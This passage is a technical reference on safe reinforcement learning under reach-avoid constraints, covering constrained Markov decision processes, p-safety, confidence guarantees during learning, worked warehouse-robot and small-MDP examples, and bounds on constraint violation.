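# Online reinforcement learning under reach-avoid constraints: what can be guaranteed while the policy is being learned

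## Background: learning by trial in a Markov decision process

Online reinforcement learning under reach-avoid constraints is a problem in safe reinforcement learning. This branch of machine learning studies systems that learn by trial and must keep the risk of harm within a limit as they learn. In a reach-avoid task, the system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe region. The system starts without information about how its surroundings will respond to its actions and must gather it by acting, but the limit on risk applies from the first trial.

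Nearly all of this work uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which the outcome of each depends partly on chance. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s.

### States, actions, costs and policies

Take a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse floor to a loading dock. The floor has an open stairwell in it. Divide the floor into squares: the square under the robot is the *state*, and the *actions* are the commands to drive one square north, south, east or west. The floor is slippery in places, so a command does not settle where the robot ends up. The *transition probability* P(x, a, y) is the probability that a robot on square x, given command a, stands on square y one step later:

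$$P(x,a,y)=\Pr[X_{t+1}=y \mid X_t=x,\ A_t=a].$$

The process is called "Markov" because, in this formula, the next square depends only on the present square and the command, not on the route the robot took. This restricts the model less than it seems to, because the modeller can put more into the state. If the wheels slip more at speed, the state has to include the speed as well as the square. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a large enough state makes any process Markovian. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had to enlarge the state in a similar way for a remote-controlled race car. Its motors and motion-capture system both had delays, so the learner received the last five measurements at every step, 45 numbers in all.

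Each action also has a *cost* c(x, a), here one unit per move for time and battery charge. Much of the literature uses rewards to maximise, which are costs with the sign changed, while control engineers prefer to minimise costs.

A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability π(a | x) of taking each action a in each state x. A policy may always choose the same action in a given state, or it may choose at random.

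An *episode* is one run of the process from the initial state until it ends. For the robot, this is one attempt at a crossing. The number of steps in an episode is usually random. When it is fixed beforehand and the same for every episode, it is called a finite horizon, written N here. The learner goes through K episodes, and somebody has to put the robot back on its starting square after each one. This is a burden outside a simulator, and Vignola and colleagues list manual resets among the limitations of their method.

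Suppose two routes lead to the dock. The long one takes 20 moves and stays well clear of the stairwell. The short one takes 10 moves, but on each of three squares the robot has a 0.01 probability of sliding into the stairwell. The risk of sliding in during one trip by the short route is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent.

### Learning without the transition probabilities

Anyone who knew the transition probabilities could calculate those 3 per cent and find the best policy without switching the robot on. Murphy distinguishes dynamic programming from reinforcement learning on this basis. Dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, and it solves the problem if the probabilities are known and the states and actions fit in a table. Reinforcement learning is for the more usual case in which the probabilities are unknown.

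The probability of an entire episode shows exactly what is missing. For a run that starts in x₀ and passes through x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, it is

$$\Pr(a_0,x_1,a_1,\dots,x_T \mid x_0)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid x_t)\,P(x_t,a_t,x_{t+1}).$$

The learner knows every factor π(a | x) because it chose the policy, but it knows none of the factors P(x, a, y), so it cannot calculate how dangerous the policy is.

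*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop that all standard algorithms share. The learner observes the state, takes an action, observes the next state and the reward, and uses the record of such transitions to improve its policy. In the simplest case the record is a table of counts. If the robot has driven east from a certain square 200 times and slid into the stairwell twice, the estimated probability of that slide is 0.01.

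The robot has counts only for actions it has tried. If it always takes the long route, it gathers no observations about the short one and will keep using 20 moves per crossing without finding out whether it needs to. So it has to take some actions *because* it knows little about them, which is called exploration. Exploration in a board game occasionally loses a game, which hardly matters, but in the warehouse it can destroy a robot or injure somebody on the stairs.

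Vignola and colleagues treat every interaction with a system of uncertain dynamics as exploratory, and so as a possible cause of catastrophic failure. They argue that safe exploration is ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody could certify any policy as safe, including the first one. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) makes a similar point: without further assumptions, a learner cannot explore an unknown system and avoid all violations, because it cannot identify an action as unsafe before trying it at least once. Every guarantee in this field therefore depends on prior knowledge or assumptions that the designers supply, and evaluating these is a large part of evaluating the guarantee.

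### Online and offline learning

In *online* learning, the learner collects data by acting in the real system, typically with its latest policy, and uses each batch to choose the next policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) formalizes this as a learner that interacts with an unknown Markov decision process for a given number of episodes and selects a policy at the beginning of each. We write π_k for the policy of episode k.

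In *offline* learning, the learner trains only on a fixed set of transitions recorded beforehand under some other policy, perhaps a human driver's. As Levine and colleagues define it, the learner does not interact with the real system during training, and the policy goes into use only when training is complete. They explain that people want this because online data are expensive to collect in robotics, education and healthcare, and dangerous to collect in healthcare and autonomous driving. The drawback is that the recordings may contain little information about the states a new policy leads to. If the human driver never took the short route, the learner cannot determine its risk from the recordings, however much computation it uses.

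In this report, training in a simulator counts as offline, even though the learner acts, fails and tries again as it would online. This is because a simulated fall harms nothing, and where failures happen matters more for safety than the form of the algorithm. A weakness of training in a simulator is that the real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one.

Online learning can also follow offline learning. Vignola and colleagues first trained their race car's model on recordings of real driving, then let it continue learning on the track, where the car had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. They argue that nothing could be guaranteed during the online phase without prior knowledge, which the recordings supplied.

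### The constrained Markov decision process

The cost of a crossing does not measure how dangerous it is. If the only cost is one unit per move, the robot's lowest-cost policy may well be to drive straight into the stairwell, since a fall ends the episode.

Adding a penalty for falling to the objective works poorly when the requirement is a limit on risk. Suppose the warehouse allows falls in at most 1 per cent of crossings, and the robot minimises its expected number of moves plus the expected penalty. If the penalty is less than about 340 moves, the robot always takes the short route, with a 3 per cent risk of falling. If the penalty is higher, it always takes the long route, with no risk. No penalty singles out a policy with a risk of 1 per cent. The threshold also depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not have.

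A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two quantities apart. It has a second cost function d(x, a) alongside the first, and a limit ℓ on its expected total:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(X_t,A_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d(X_t,A_t)\Big]\le \ell .$$

Here 𝔼_π is the average over all the episodes that policy π might produce, and T is the length of the episode. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and calls it the prevalent one in safe reinforcement learning.

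For the robot, let d(x, a) be the chance that command a on square x drops it into the stairwell. The expected sum of these chances over an episode is the probability of a fall, which we call the failure probability S(π). The limit ℓ becomes a permitted probability of failure p, and the problem is to minimise the expected cost subject to S(π) ≤ p, as Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026) state it in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*. A policy that meets the limit is *p-safe*. With p = 0.01 and the two routes above, the robot does best by taking the short route in about one episode out of three. Its risk of falling is then 1 per cent, and it needs about 17 moves on average instead of 20.

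Many texts, including the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, multiply the costs of step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is typically a little below 1, so that later costs weigh less. This is harmless for battery charge but distorts a limit on falls, because with γ = 0.95, a fall at step 20 counts as only 0.36 of a fall. Mazumdar and colleagues add up the risk without a discount, so their constraint can still be read as a limit on a probability.

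### The limit has to hold while the robot learns

As written, the formula applies only to the final policy. A learner could satisfy it by sending the robot down the stairwell a few hundred times, using those falls to estimate the slide probabilities accurately, and then returning a p-safe policy. Vignola and colleagues point out that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes meet the limit at convergence but may violate it during learning.

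For a learner in a simulator that is perfectly acceptable. For one that learns on the warehouse floor it defeats the purpose, and much of the field has written the stronger demand into its definitions. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as good performance under constraints that hold in training and in deployment alike. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ask the same of a robot that could irrevocably damage its own hardware, and add that it makes no difference whether the damaging action was exploratory. In symbols, the demand is

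$$S(\pi_k)\le p\qquad\text{for every episode } k=1,\dots,K,$$

with a final policy that is also close to the cheapest p-safe one. These two aims pull against each other. The short route saves moves, the robot can learn its risk only by driving it, and until it has learned the risk it has no grounds for driving it often. How the learner can satisfy both, and at what price, is the problem that the rest of this reference takes up.

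### Two probabilities: p and δ

No learner can guarantee the displayed inequality with certainty, because it learns about the floor from samples, which can be misleading. On the short route, with its true risk of 3 per cent, the robot will make fifty crossings in a row without a fall with probability 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. A learner that estimates the risk from the observed frequency of falls would then put it at zero and send the robot by the short route every time, at three times the permitted risk, with nothing in its data to reveal the error. A more careful learner would need about 300 crossings without a fall to be 95 per cent confident that the risk of a crossing is below 1 per cent, and even then the true risk could be higher.

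Guarantees therefore come with a second probability around the first:

$$\Pr\big[\,S(\pi_k)\le p\ \text{ for all } k=1,\dots,K\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

If a robot learns from scratch in each of a thousand warehouses with identical floors, and δ = 0.05, then on average the robots in at least 950 of them use a p-safe policy in every episode. In each of the others, at least one policy exceeds the limit, and the guarantee does not bound by how much.

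So p allows for falls caused by the slippery floor, which could happen even if the robot knew every transition probability exactly. The confidence parameter δ accounts for the uncertainty of learning from data, and could be zero if the robot had that exact knowledge. A learning run where the guarantees hold can still contain falls. With p = 0.01 and K = 500, policies that use up the whole allowance produce five falls on average, and the chance of no falls is below 1 per cent.

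The words "for all k" inside the brackets matter because a guarantee that held only for each episode separately would, at δ = 0.05, permit an average of 25 unsafe policies in 500 episodes. Vignola and colleagues state their guarantee explicitly for every episode at once. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) in effect does the same, since it aims for zero violation over the learning run with probability at least 1−δ. Mazumdar and colleagues word theirs for "the policy π_k", which is less clear, though their allowance for estimation error does depend on the number of episodes K, as it should if the guarantee is to cover the whole run. Their theorem also has 1−2δ where others have 1−δ, so a user who wants 95 per cent confidence has to set δ to 0.025.

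If someone is about to stand near the stairwell during one particular episode, the probability of a fall in that episode is at most p + δ, because the policy is p-safe except with probability at most δ, and the guarantee doesn't cover that exception. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6 per cent, most of it due to δ. Tightening p to 0.001 would barely improve the bound. Reducing δ would improve it more, and δ tends to be easier to reduce than p. In the method of Mazumdar and colleagues, the allowance for estimation error depends on δ only through the logarithm of K/δ.

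## Stating a task by target states and unsafe states

So far, the limit S(π) ≤ p has relied on an informal idea of a fall. To make it exact, the designer sorts the states into a target set E, an unsafe set U and the remaining *ordinary states*. In the warehouse, E is the square at the loading dock, U is the stairwell and the rest of the floor is ordinary. Mazumdar and colleagues call the ordinary states the living set. Other texts call them the "taboo set", which is confusing because the robot is allowed to drive there. No state may belong to two groups, and the designer has to define the groups before learning starts, so a guarantee about S(π) covers only the dangers that the designer thought to include in U.

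### Which set the process hits first

For any set of states A, the *first hitting time* τ_A is the number of steps until the process first stands in A. If that never happens, τ_A is infinite. A run fails if it hits U before E, and the failure probability from state x is

$$S_\pi(x)=\Pr_\pi[\tau_U<\tau_E \mid X_0=x].$$

S(π) is short for the value at the initial state. A run that never hits the target set or the unsafe set has two infinite hitting times, neither smaller than the other, so it does not count as a failure.

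The term "p-safe" comes from work by Rafal Wisniewski and Manuela Bujorianu on systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches; Mazumdar and colleagues trace it to a 2017 conference paper. *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains* (Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris, 2020) defined it for Markov processes without actions, and *Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) extended it to decision processes. Wisniewski and Bujorianu require S_π(x) ≤ p from every ordinary state. Mazumdar and colleagues require it only from the initial state, which is a much weaker condition, and "p-safe" has that meaning here. With p = 0.01, a policy may pass through a square from which half of all runs fail, if it gets there in at most 2 per cent of episodes.

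### The failure probability as a sum of one-step risks

For a general unsafe set U, the cost d(x, a) of the warehouse example becomes the one-step risk

$$\kappa(x,a)=\sum_{y\in U}P(x,a,y),$$

the probability that action a in state x leads straight into U. Its expected sum over an episode equals S(π) for the following reason.

Let τ be the time at which the process first hits U or E, whichever comes sooner. To fail at step t+1, a run must still be among the ordinary states at step t and must then move into U. By the Markov property, that last move has probability κ(X_t, A_t), whatever route the run took to get there. The probability of failing at exactly step t+1 is therefore the average of κ(X_t, A_t) over all runs, with zero entered for those that have already stopped. No run can have two first hits, so the probabilities for the different steps add up:

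$$S_\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\kappa(X_t,A_t)\,\Big|\,X_0=x\Big].$$

Only the average of the sum over runs is a probability, and in a single run the sum can exceed 1. For example, if a robot makes 200 moves beside the stairwell, each with a risk of 0.01, and survives, its sum is 2.

The sum has to stop at τ. In *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014) write the probability of success without a stopping time, so they need an expected sum of products. For each step at which the process might arrive, they multiply together a 1 for every earlier state that was ordinary and a 0 for every one that was not. They stress how far this is from the additive costs usual in Markov decision processes. Stopping the process at its first hit reduces the expression to a plain sum.

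Splitting off the first step of the sum gives a recursion for every ordinary state x:

$$S_\pi(x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\Big[\kappa(x,a)+\sum_{y\ \text{ordinary}}P(x,a,y)\,S_\pi(y)\Big].$$

A run fails on its next move, or it moves to another ordinary state and fails from there. The inner sum leaves out E because a run that has arrived can no longer fail, and it leaves out U because κ already counts the move into U. If κ is kept but S is set to 1 on U, because a run that starts there has already failed, a sum over all states y counts that move twice. An action with a risk of 0.8 would then come out at 1.6. Wisniewski and Bujorianu give two correct versions. One has S = 1 on U, S = 0 on E and no κ; the other is the recursion above. Mazumdar and colleagues print κ together with a sum over all y, which is correct only if S is zero on U.

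With finitely many states, the recursion is a system of linear equations, one for each ordinary state. It can also be solved iteratively, by setting S = 0 everywhere on the right-hand side, computing the left-hand side, and repeatedly substituting the result back in. After n rounds, the values are the probabilities of failing within n steps. Wisniewski and Bujorianu show that the iteration converges to S_π from any starting values if the process is certain to leave the ordinary states eventually. Otherwise, the equations may have more than one solution. For example, if a robot waits on its square forever, the recursion reduces to S(x) = S(x), which every number satisfies.

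They also show that taking the minimum over actions in the recursion, instead of the average, gives the lowest failure probability any policy can achieve, which determines whether a given p is attainable. They further show that when the episode ends at τ, the expected cost obeys the same recursion with c in place of κ, so a method that can compute the failure probability can also compute the expected cost, and vice versa.

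### A five-state example

Mazumdar and colleagues test their algorithms on a process small enough to work out by hand. States 1, 2 and 3 are ordinary, state 4 is unsafe and state 5 is the target. Every episode starts in state 1 and ends in state 4 or state 5, after at most three moves. There are two actions:

| State | Action | Next state (probability) | Risk κ | Cost c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 (0.9), 3 (0.1) | 0 | −0.1 |
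| 1 | 2 | 2 (0.1), 3 (0.9) | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 (0.8), 5 (0.2) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 (0.2), 5 (0.8) | 0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 (0.8), 5 (0.2) | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 (1) | 0 | −0.1 |

The costs are negative, so they act as rewards, and the two dangerous choices have the largest rewards. The permitted failure probability is p = 0.5, which is far too high for a warehouse but convenient for a test.

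A policy that always takes action 2 never runs a one-step risk, so S = 0. A policy that always takes action 1 has S(2) = S(3) = 0.8, and since state 1 leads to one or the other,

$$S(1)=0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.8=0.8.$$

For a policy that tosses a fair coin in every state, it is easiest to work backwards from state 3:

$$\begin{aligned}S(3)&=0.5\times0.8=0.4\\ S(2)&=0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2\times0.4=0.44\\ S(1)&=0.5\times0.44+0.5\times0.4=0.42.\end{aligned}$$

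The last line uses the fact that the coin makes states 2 and 3 equally likely after the first move. So at p = 0.5, the coin-tossing policy and the policy of always taking action 2 are p-safe, but the policy of always taking action 1 is not.

The same calculation with c in place of κ gives expected costs of −0.202 for always taking action 2, −0.32 for always taking action 1 and −0.3125 for the coin. The coin's expected cost is almost as low as that of always taking action 1, at about half the risk, because action 1 in state 1 usually leads to state 2, where the dangerous choice has a cost of only −0.2. The coin leads more often to state 3, where that choice has a cost of −0.4. The best p-safe policy has an expected cost of about −0.397. It uses the whole risk allowance and has a failure probability of 0.8 from state 3, and it would not qualify under Wisniewski and Bujorianu's stricter definition.

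### What counts as a violation

S(π) is one of several numerical measures of how well a policy reaches the target states while avoiding unsafe ones. The alternatives differ in how they treat late arrival, what they require after arrival, and whether they count a second unsafe step as worse than the first.

The version with a deadline is older than p-safety and comes from stochastic reachability, a branch of control theory. Abate and colleagues (2008) studied the probability that a controlled random system stays inside a safe set over a fixed number of steps, and Summers and Lygeros added a target to reach within those steps. Kariotoglou and colleagues list aircraft conflicts in uncertain wind and the evacuation of buildings among the applications. They compute the largest achievable probability of success backwards from the last step, N. At step N, states in E have value 1 and all others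 have value 0, so missing the deadline counts as failure, just as entering an unsafe state does. At each earlier step, states in E have value 1, unsafe states have value 0, and an ordinary state takes the best expected value over its actions.

That work maximises only the probability of success. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) notes that this can produce overly cautious behaviour. In one of its simulated environments, a policy that balanced cost against success improved the objective from −3509 to −1367 but increased the risk of failure.

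Ni and Kamgarpour (2024), in *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, keep the deadline and turn the probability into a constraint. They require success with at least a given probability, for which they write δ; in the notation used here it is 1−p. Their failure probability is

$$F_N(\pi)=1-\Pr_\pi[\tau_E<\tau_U\ \text{and}\ \tau_E\le N].$$

F_N is never smaller than S(π), because a run that arrives safely and on time counts as a failure under neither measure. The gap can be large. With a deadline of 15 moves, the robot's long route of 20 moves fails with probability 1, although it never goes near the stairwell, and the short route fails in 3 per cent of crossings. A designer who uses F_N has to accept that a late delivery and a wrecked robot count equally toward the limit. In the five-state example, always taking action 2 gives S = 0 and F₂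 = 0.02, since one run in fifty passes through both state 2 and state 3 and needs a third move.

Open-ended episodes have the opposite problem, because a robot that never leaves its starting square has S = 0 and is p-safe for every p. Mazumdar and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the process is certain to reach the target eventually under every policy. The assumption fails if the robot can be commanded to stand still. They then conclude from it that some number T_max bounds the length of every episode, but this does not follow. If each command has a one in ten chance of spinning the wheels without moving the robot, the robot will still reach the target eventually with probability 1, but no fixed number of steps is always enough. The bound is best read as an additional assumption. It holds in the five-state example, where they set T_max to 5 and three moves always suffice.

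Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) gave their reason for preferring open-ended episodes in an earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*. A process can satisfy a safety limit over a fixed horizon and still enter an unsafe state later. This is a sound objection to a limit that only requires the process to avoid U for N steps, but it is weaker against F_N, which already counts every run that has not reached the target by step N as a failure.

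Neither S nor F_N covers what happens after arrival. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that enters its target area too fast to stop inside it. A *reach-avoid-stay* task requires the system to reach the target, remain there forever and avoid unsafe states throughout. The paper uses worst cases instead of probabilities. A starting state qualifies only if some policy succeeds against every disturbance within given bounds, so there is no p to choose. The method first finds the part of the target where the system can stay indefinitely, then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with that part as the target. The paper proves that the result is exactly the set of states from which the full task is possible. The warehouse task could use the same idea by including speed in the state and admitting only slow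 arrivals to E.

The remaining choice is whether an episode ends when the robot enters an unsafe state. A robot can drive out of a patch of spilled oil but not out of a stairwell. In their 2024 paper, Mazumdar and colleagues end the episode at the first unsafe state. In 2026 they let it continue until the robot reaches the target, citing robots that stray briefly into unsafe regions and medical treatments with adverse but reversible outcomes. Their five-state example still ends at the first unsafe state. For a given policy, S(π) is the same under both rules because it depends only on what happens up to τ. It therefore doesn't reflect how long the robot stays in the oil after first touching it, or how often it returns. The cost does change, because it now accumulates until the robot reaches the target.

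A limit on the expected *number* of unsafe steps does take account of that. *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) compares such a limit with one on the probability that a run contains any unsafe step. If the expected number is at most p, the probability is also at most p, but the expected number can exceed p even when the probability does not. A limit on the expected number can be too strict. When a visit to the oil lasts five steps on average, a limit of 0.01 expected steps allows visits in only 0.2 per cent of runs. It can also be too loose, because a limit of one expected step permits an unsafe step in every run. Chen and Paternain therefore consider expected totals generally unsuitable where safety is critical. If the first unsafe state ends the episode, a run contains at most one unsafe step, so the expected number equals the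 probability.

The table applies these definitions to four crossings, with a deadline of N = 15 and the oil as the unsafe set.

| Crossing | Failure under S | Failure under F₁₅ | Failure under reach-avoid-stay | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the start for ever | no | yes | yes | 0 |
| Arrives at move 20 and stays | no | yes | no | 0 |
| Arrives at move 10, then rolls out onto clean floor | no | no | yes | 0 |
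| Spends three steps in oil, arrives at move 10 and stays | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

### Why the best policy may need memory

If a run can continue after an unsafe state, you can no longer tell from the current state whether the run has already failed, and the best action may depend on whether it has. Ni and Kamgarpour demonstrate this with an example that has six states and a horizon of N = 3. From s0 the process moves to s1 or to the unsafe state s2, with probability 0.5 each, and both lead to s3. At s3 the policy chooses between action a0, which leads to the target s4, and action a1, which leads to s5, an unsafe state that gives a reward of 1. The policy must succeed with probability at least 0.4, so p = 0.6.

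Runs through s2 have failed before they reach s3, and nothing done there can rescue them. A policy that remembers the route can take a1 after s2 every time and collect the reward. After s1, it takes a0 with probability 0.8, which gives the required success probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and it takes a1 otherwise. Its expected reward is

$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2=0.6.$$

A policy without memory must treat all runs in s3 alike. To succeed with probability 0.4, it has to take a0 with probability 0.8, even after s2, where a0 doesn't improve the chance of success. It takes a1 in the remaining 20 per cent of runs, for an expected reward of 0.2. Ni and Kamgarpour report 0.1 because they count only the runs through s1 and omit another 0.1 from those through s2. Their conclusion still holds, since the policy with memory earns 0.6, three times as much.

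Remembering whole routes would be hopeless in a larger problem, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the run. Fortunately, the policy needs only one fact about the past. Ni and Kamgarpour add a variable y to the state, a technique they take from Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*. It has the values 0 for failed, 1 for under way and 2 for arrived. A run that starts in an ordinary state begins with y = 1. On the first visit to an unsafe state y changes to 0, on the first visit to a target state it changes to 2, and after either change it stays fixed. The run has succeeded exactly if y = 2 at step N, so the constraint reduces to

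$$\Pr_\pi[y_N=2]\ge 1-p .$$

This is an ordinary expected cost, counted once at the end. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that some policy that depends only on the step number, the state and y is as good as any policy with full memory. The result assumes that at least one policy meets the limit with some margin and that the problem satisfies some continuity conditions, which always hold for finite sets of states and actions. In the example, s3 splits into "s3, under way" and "s3, failed", and the policy can treat them differently. Tracking y multiplies the number of states by up to three.

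The resulting policy may not be one that anybody wants. In the oil patch example, the robot would be careful until it first touched the oil and then take the fastest way to the dock, through more oil if necessary, because further contact in that run would not count against the limit. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, object to a related effect. If the objective averages over safe and unsafe runs together, and unsafe runs have low costs, the best policy deliberately violates the safety constraint up to the permitted probability. They propose minimising the cost of the safe runs only, since the battery use of a crashed quadcopter, for example, does not matter. They show that this problem also becomes a constrained Markov decision process once the state is enlarged. In the six-state example, their objective would remove the incentive to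 enter an unsafe state, because every run that earns the reward has entered one.

The need for memory also exposes a gap in the 2026 method of Mazumdar and colleagues, who let the process leave U but look for a policy that depends only on the current state. The gap exists even when the transition probabilities are known. They calculate how often each action occurs before and after the first unsafe state, add the two frequencies, and derive a single policy from the totals. Suppose that s5 in the six-state example leads to s4, so that every run reaches the target, as they assume. In s3, the frequencies before failure are 0.4 for a0 and 0.1 for a1, and the frequency after failure is 0.5 for a1. The resulting policy chooses a1 with probability 0.6 on every visit to s3, so it enters an unsafe state before the target with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, although the limit is 0.6. Letting the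 policy depend on whether the run has already failed fixes this. Ending the episode at the first unsafe state, as in their five-state example, also fixes it, because every run still in progress has then been safe so far.

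## What can be promised about violations during learning

S(π) measures the risk of a single policy. A learner uses K policies, π₁ to π_K, so a guarantee about its safety has to relate all their risks to the limit p. Guarantees of very different strength have similar names in the literature, and four of them cover most of it. Below, a *violation* is an episode whose policy has a failure probability above p, whether or not anything goes wrong in that episode. An *unsafe entry* is the accident itself, such as the robot entering the stairwell, and it can happen even when the policy's failure probability is within the limit.

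The weakest promise concerns the *net violation*, the sum of all the differences between risk and limit:

$$V(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(S(\pi_k)-p\big).$$

The guarantee is that V(K), the sum of each episode's risk minus the limit over K episodes, grows more slowly than K, so the average difference per episode shrinks to zero or below as K grows. Because the differences are summed, an episode with a risk below the limit can offset one with a risk above it.

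The *total excess* leaves out the subtractions:

$$V^{+}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\;S(\pi_k)-p\}.$$

If this sum grows more slowly than K, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount shrinks to zero.

A stronger promise is the one from the first section: with probability at least 1−δ, S(π_k) ≤ p in every episode, which makes the total excess exactly zero. The strongest promise rules out the accident itself:

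$$\Pr\big[\text{no run enters } U \text{ in any of the } K \text{ episodes}\big]=1.$$

It forces S(π_k) = 0 for every policy that the learner uses.

Terminology varies between papers. Many authors call the net violation "weak" and the total excess "strong". *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) calls the total excess "hard constraint violation", whereas *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) reserves "hard constraints" for limits that hold in every episode. Most of this work deals with general costs over a fixed horizon of N steps. A reach-avoid task fits this setting if the first unsafe entry costs 1, everything else costs 0, and no run lasts longer than N steps.

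### How safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Let p = 0.05, and let the learner alternate between a policy with a risk of 0.10 and one with no risk.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk S(π_k) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Net violation so far | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total excess so far | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

After 1,000 episodes the net violation is zero and the total excess is 25. The net violation does not show that half of the policies had twice the permitted risk. A bad start can also leave the net violation at zero, because 900 later episodes without risk cancel 100 early episodes with a risk of 50 per cent each.

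Common algorithms behave like this. A *dual* method sets a penalty for risk, finds the best policy under that penalty, then raises the penalty if the policy was too risky and lowers it if the policy was safer than necessary. In the warehouse, with a risk limit of p = 0.01, the robot switches from the short route (3 per cent risk) to the long one (no risk) at a penalty of about 340 moves per fall. Suppose the penalty changes by 1,000 times the difference between the risk and the limit. At a penalty of 335, the robot takes the short route and the penalty rises by 20 to 355. Two crossings by the long route lower it to 345 and then 335, and the cycle repeats. One crossing in three has three times the permitted risk, for ever, although the net violation returns to zero after every cycle. The robot already knows the true risks, so more data would not help.

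*Primal-dual* methods, which improve the policy a little at each value of the Lagrange multiplier instead of solving for the best policy, can oscillate too. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* compared a standard primal-dual method with a damped version on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps. The standard method kept violating the constraint throughout the simulation. A larger learning rate made it oscillate faster, and no learning rate made the oscillations smaller.

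How much harm does the cancellation do? The paper argues that after crashing a vehicle into a wall, it does not help to drive overly safely in the next episode. For the passengers of the first trip that is plainly right. For an operator who counts wrecks it is less clear, because the expected number of failing runs is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}S(\pi_k)=pK+V(K),$$

which depends on the net violation alone. In 3,000 crossings, the oscillating robot falls 30 times on average. So does a robot that tosses a weighted coin before each crossing and takes the short route one time in three, and that robot's policy is p-safe in every episode. The two differ in how they spread the risk. With the coin, anyone who stands near the stairwell during one particular crossing faces a risk of 1 per cent. With the oscillating price, that person faces 3 per cent or none, depending on the day. A limit on the total excess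 therefore matters most where different people bear the risk of different episodes.

### Bounds on the net violation and the total excess

The best-known bounds grow like √K, and a short calculation shows where the root comes from. After n observations, the error of an estimated probability is of order 1/√n. A learner that gives every policy the benefit of the doubt, and uses it if it could be p-safe given the data so far, will exceed the limit by roughly its estimation error. If that error in episode k is about 1/√k, the excesses add up to

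$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\le 2\sqrt{K}.$$

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses four algorithms built on this optimism. Two of them solve a linear program before each episode, and their total excess is at most Õ(√K), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. The other two, a dual and a primal-dual method, need much less computation, but Efroni et al. could bound only their net violation, again by Õ(√K). They suspected that the difference came from the methods rather than the proof, and left open whether an algorithm that needs so little computation could control the total excess.

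These bounds also depend on the size of the problem. With |X| states and |A| actions, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* restates the bound for the linear programs as N²√(|X|³|A|K). For the five-state example, with N = 3, that is about 142√K if the omitted factors are set to 1. The sum of K excesses cannot be larger than K, so the bound is uninformative for the first 20,000 episodes, even though the problem is small enough to solve by hand. Such results describe how violations grow in the long run but are a poor guide to how many will occur.

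*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* answered the open question in 2024. Its method adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a penalty on large Lagrange multipliers. With the bonus, the robot no longer jumps from one route to the other at a multiplier of 340. Its probability of taking the short route falls smoothly as the multiplier rises, so the multiplier can settle where that probability is one third. The bonus also distorts the solution, so the method has to weaken it as K grows. The resulting bound on the total excess is of order K^0.93, which grows barely slower than K. The paper reports that the method did better in simulations than the bound suggests, though with settings tuned by hand. With the settings from the theorem, the method needs many episodes before it shows any benefit.

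Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, brought the bound down to Õ(√K) without a linear program. Their price has only two values. It is zero if the current policy appears to meet the limit under an optimistic estimate, and (N+1)/ρ if it does not. Here ρ is the *margin*, the distance between the limit and the risk of the safest policy:

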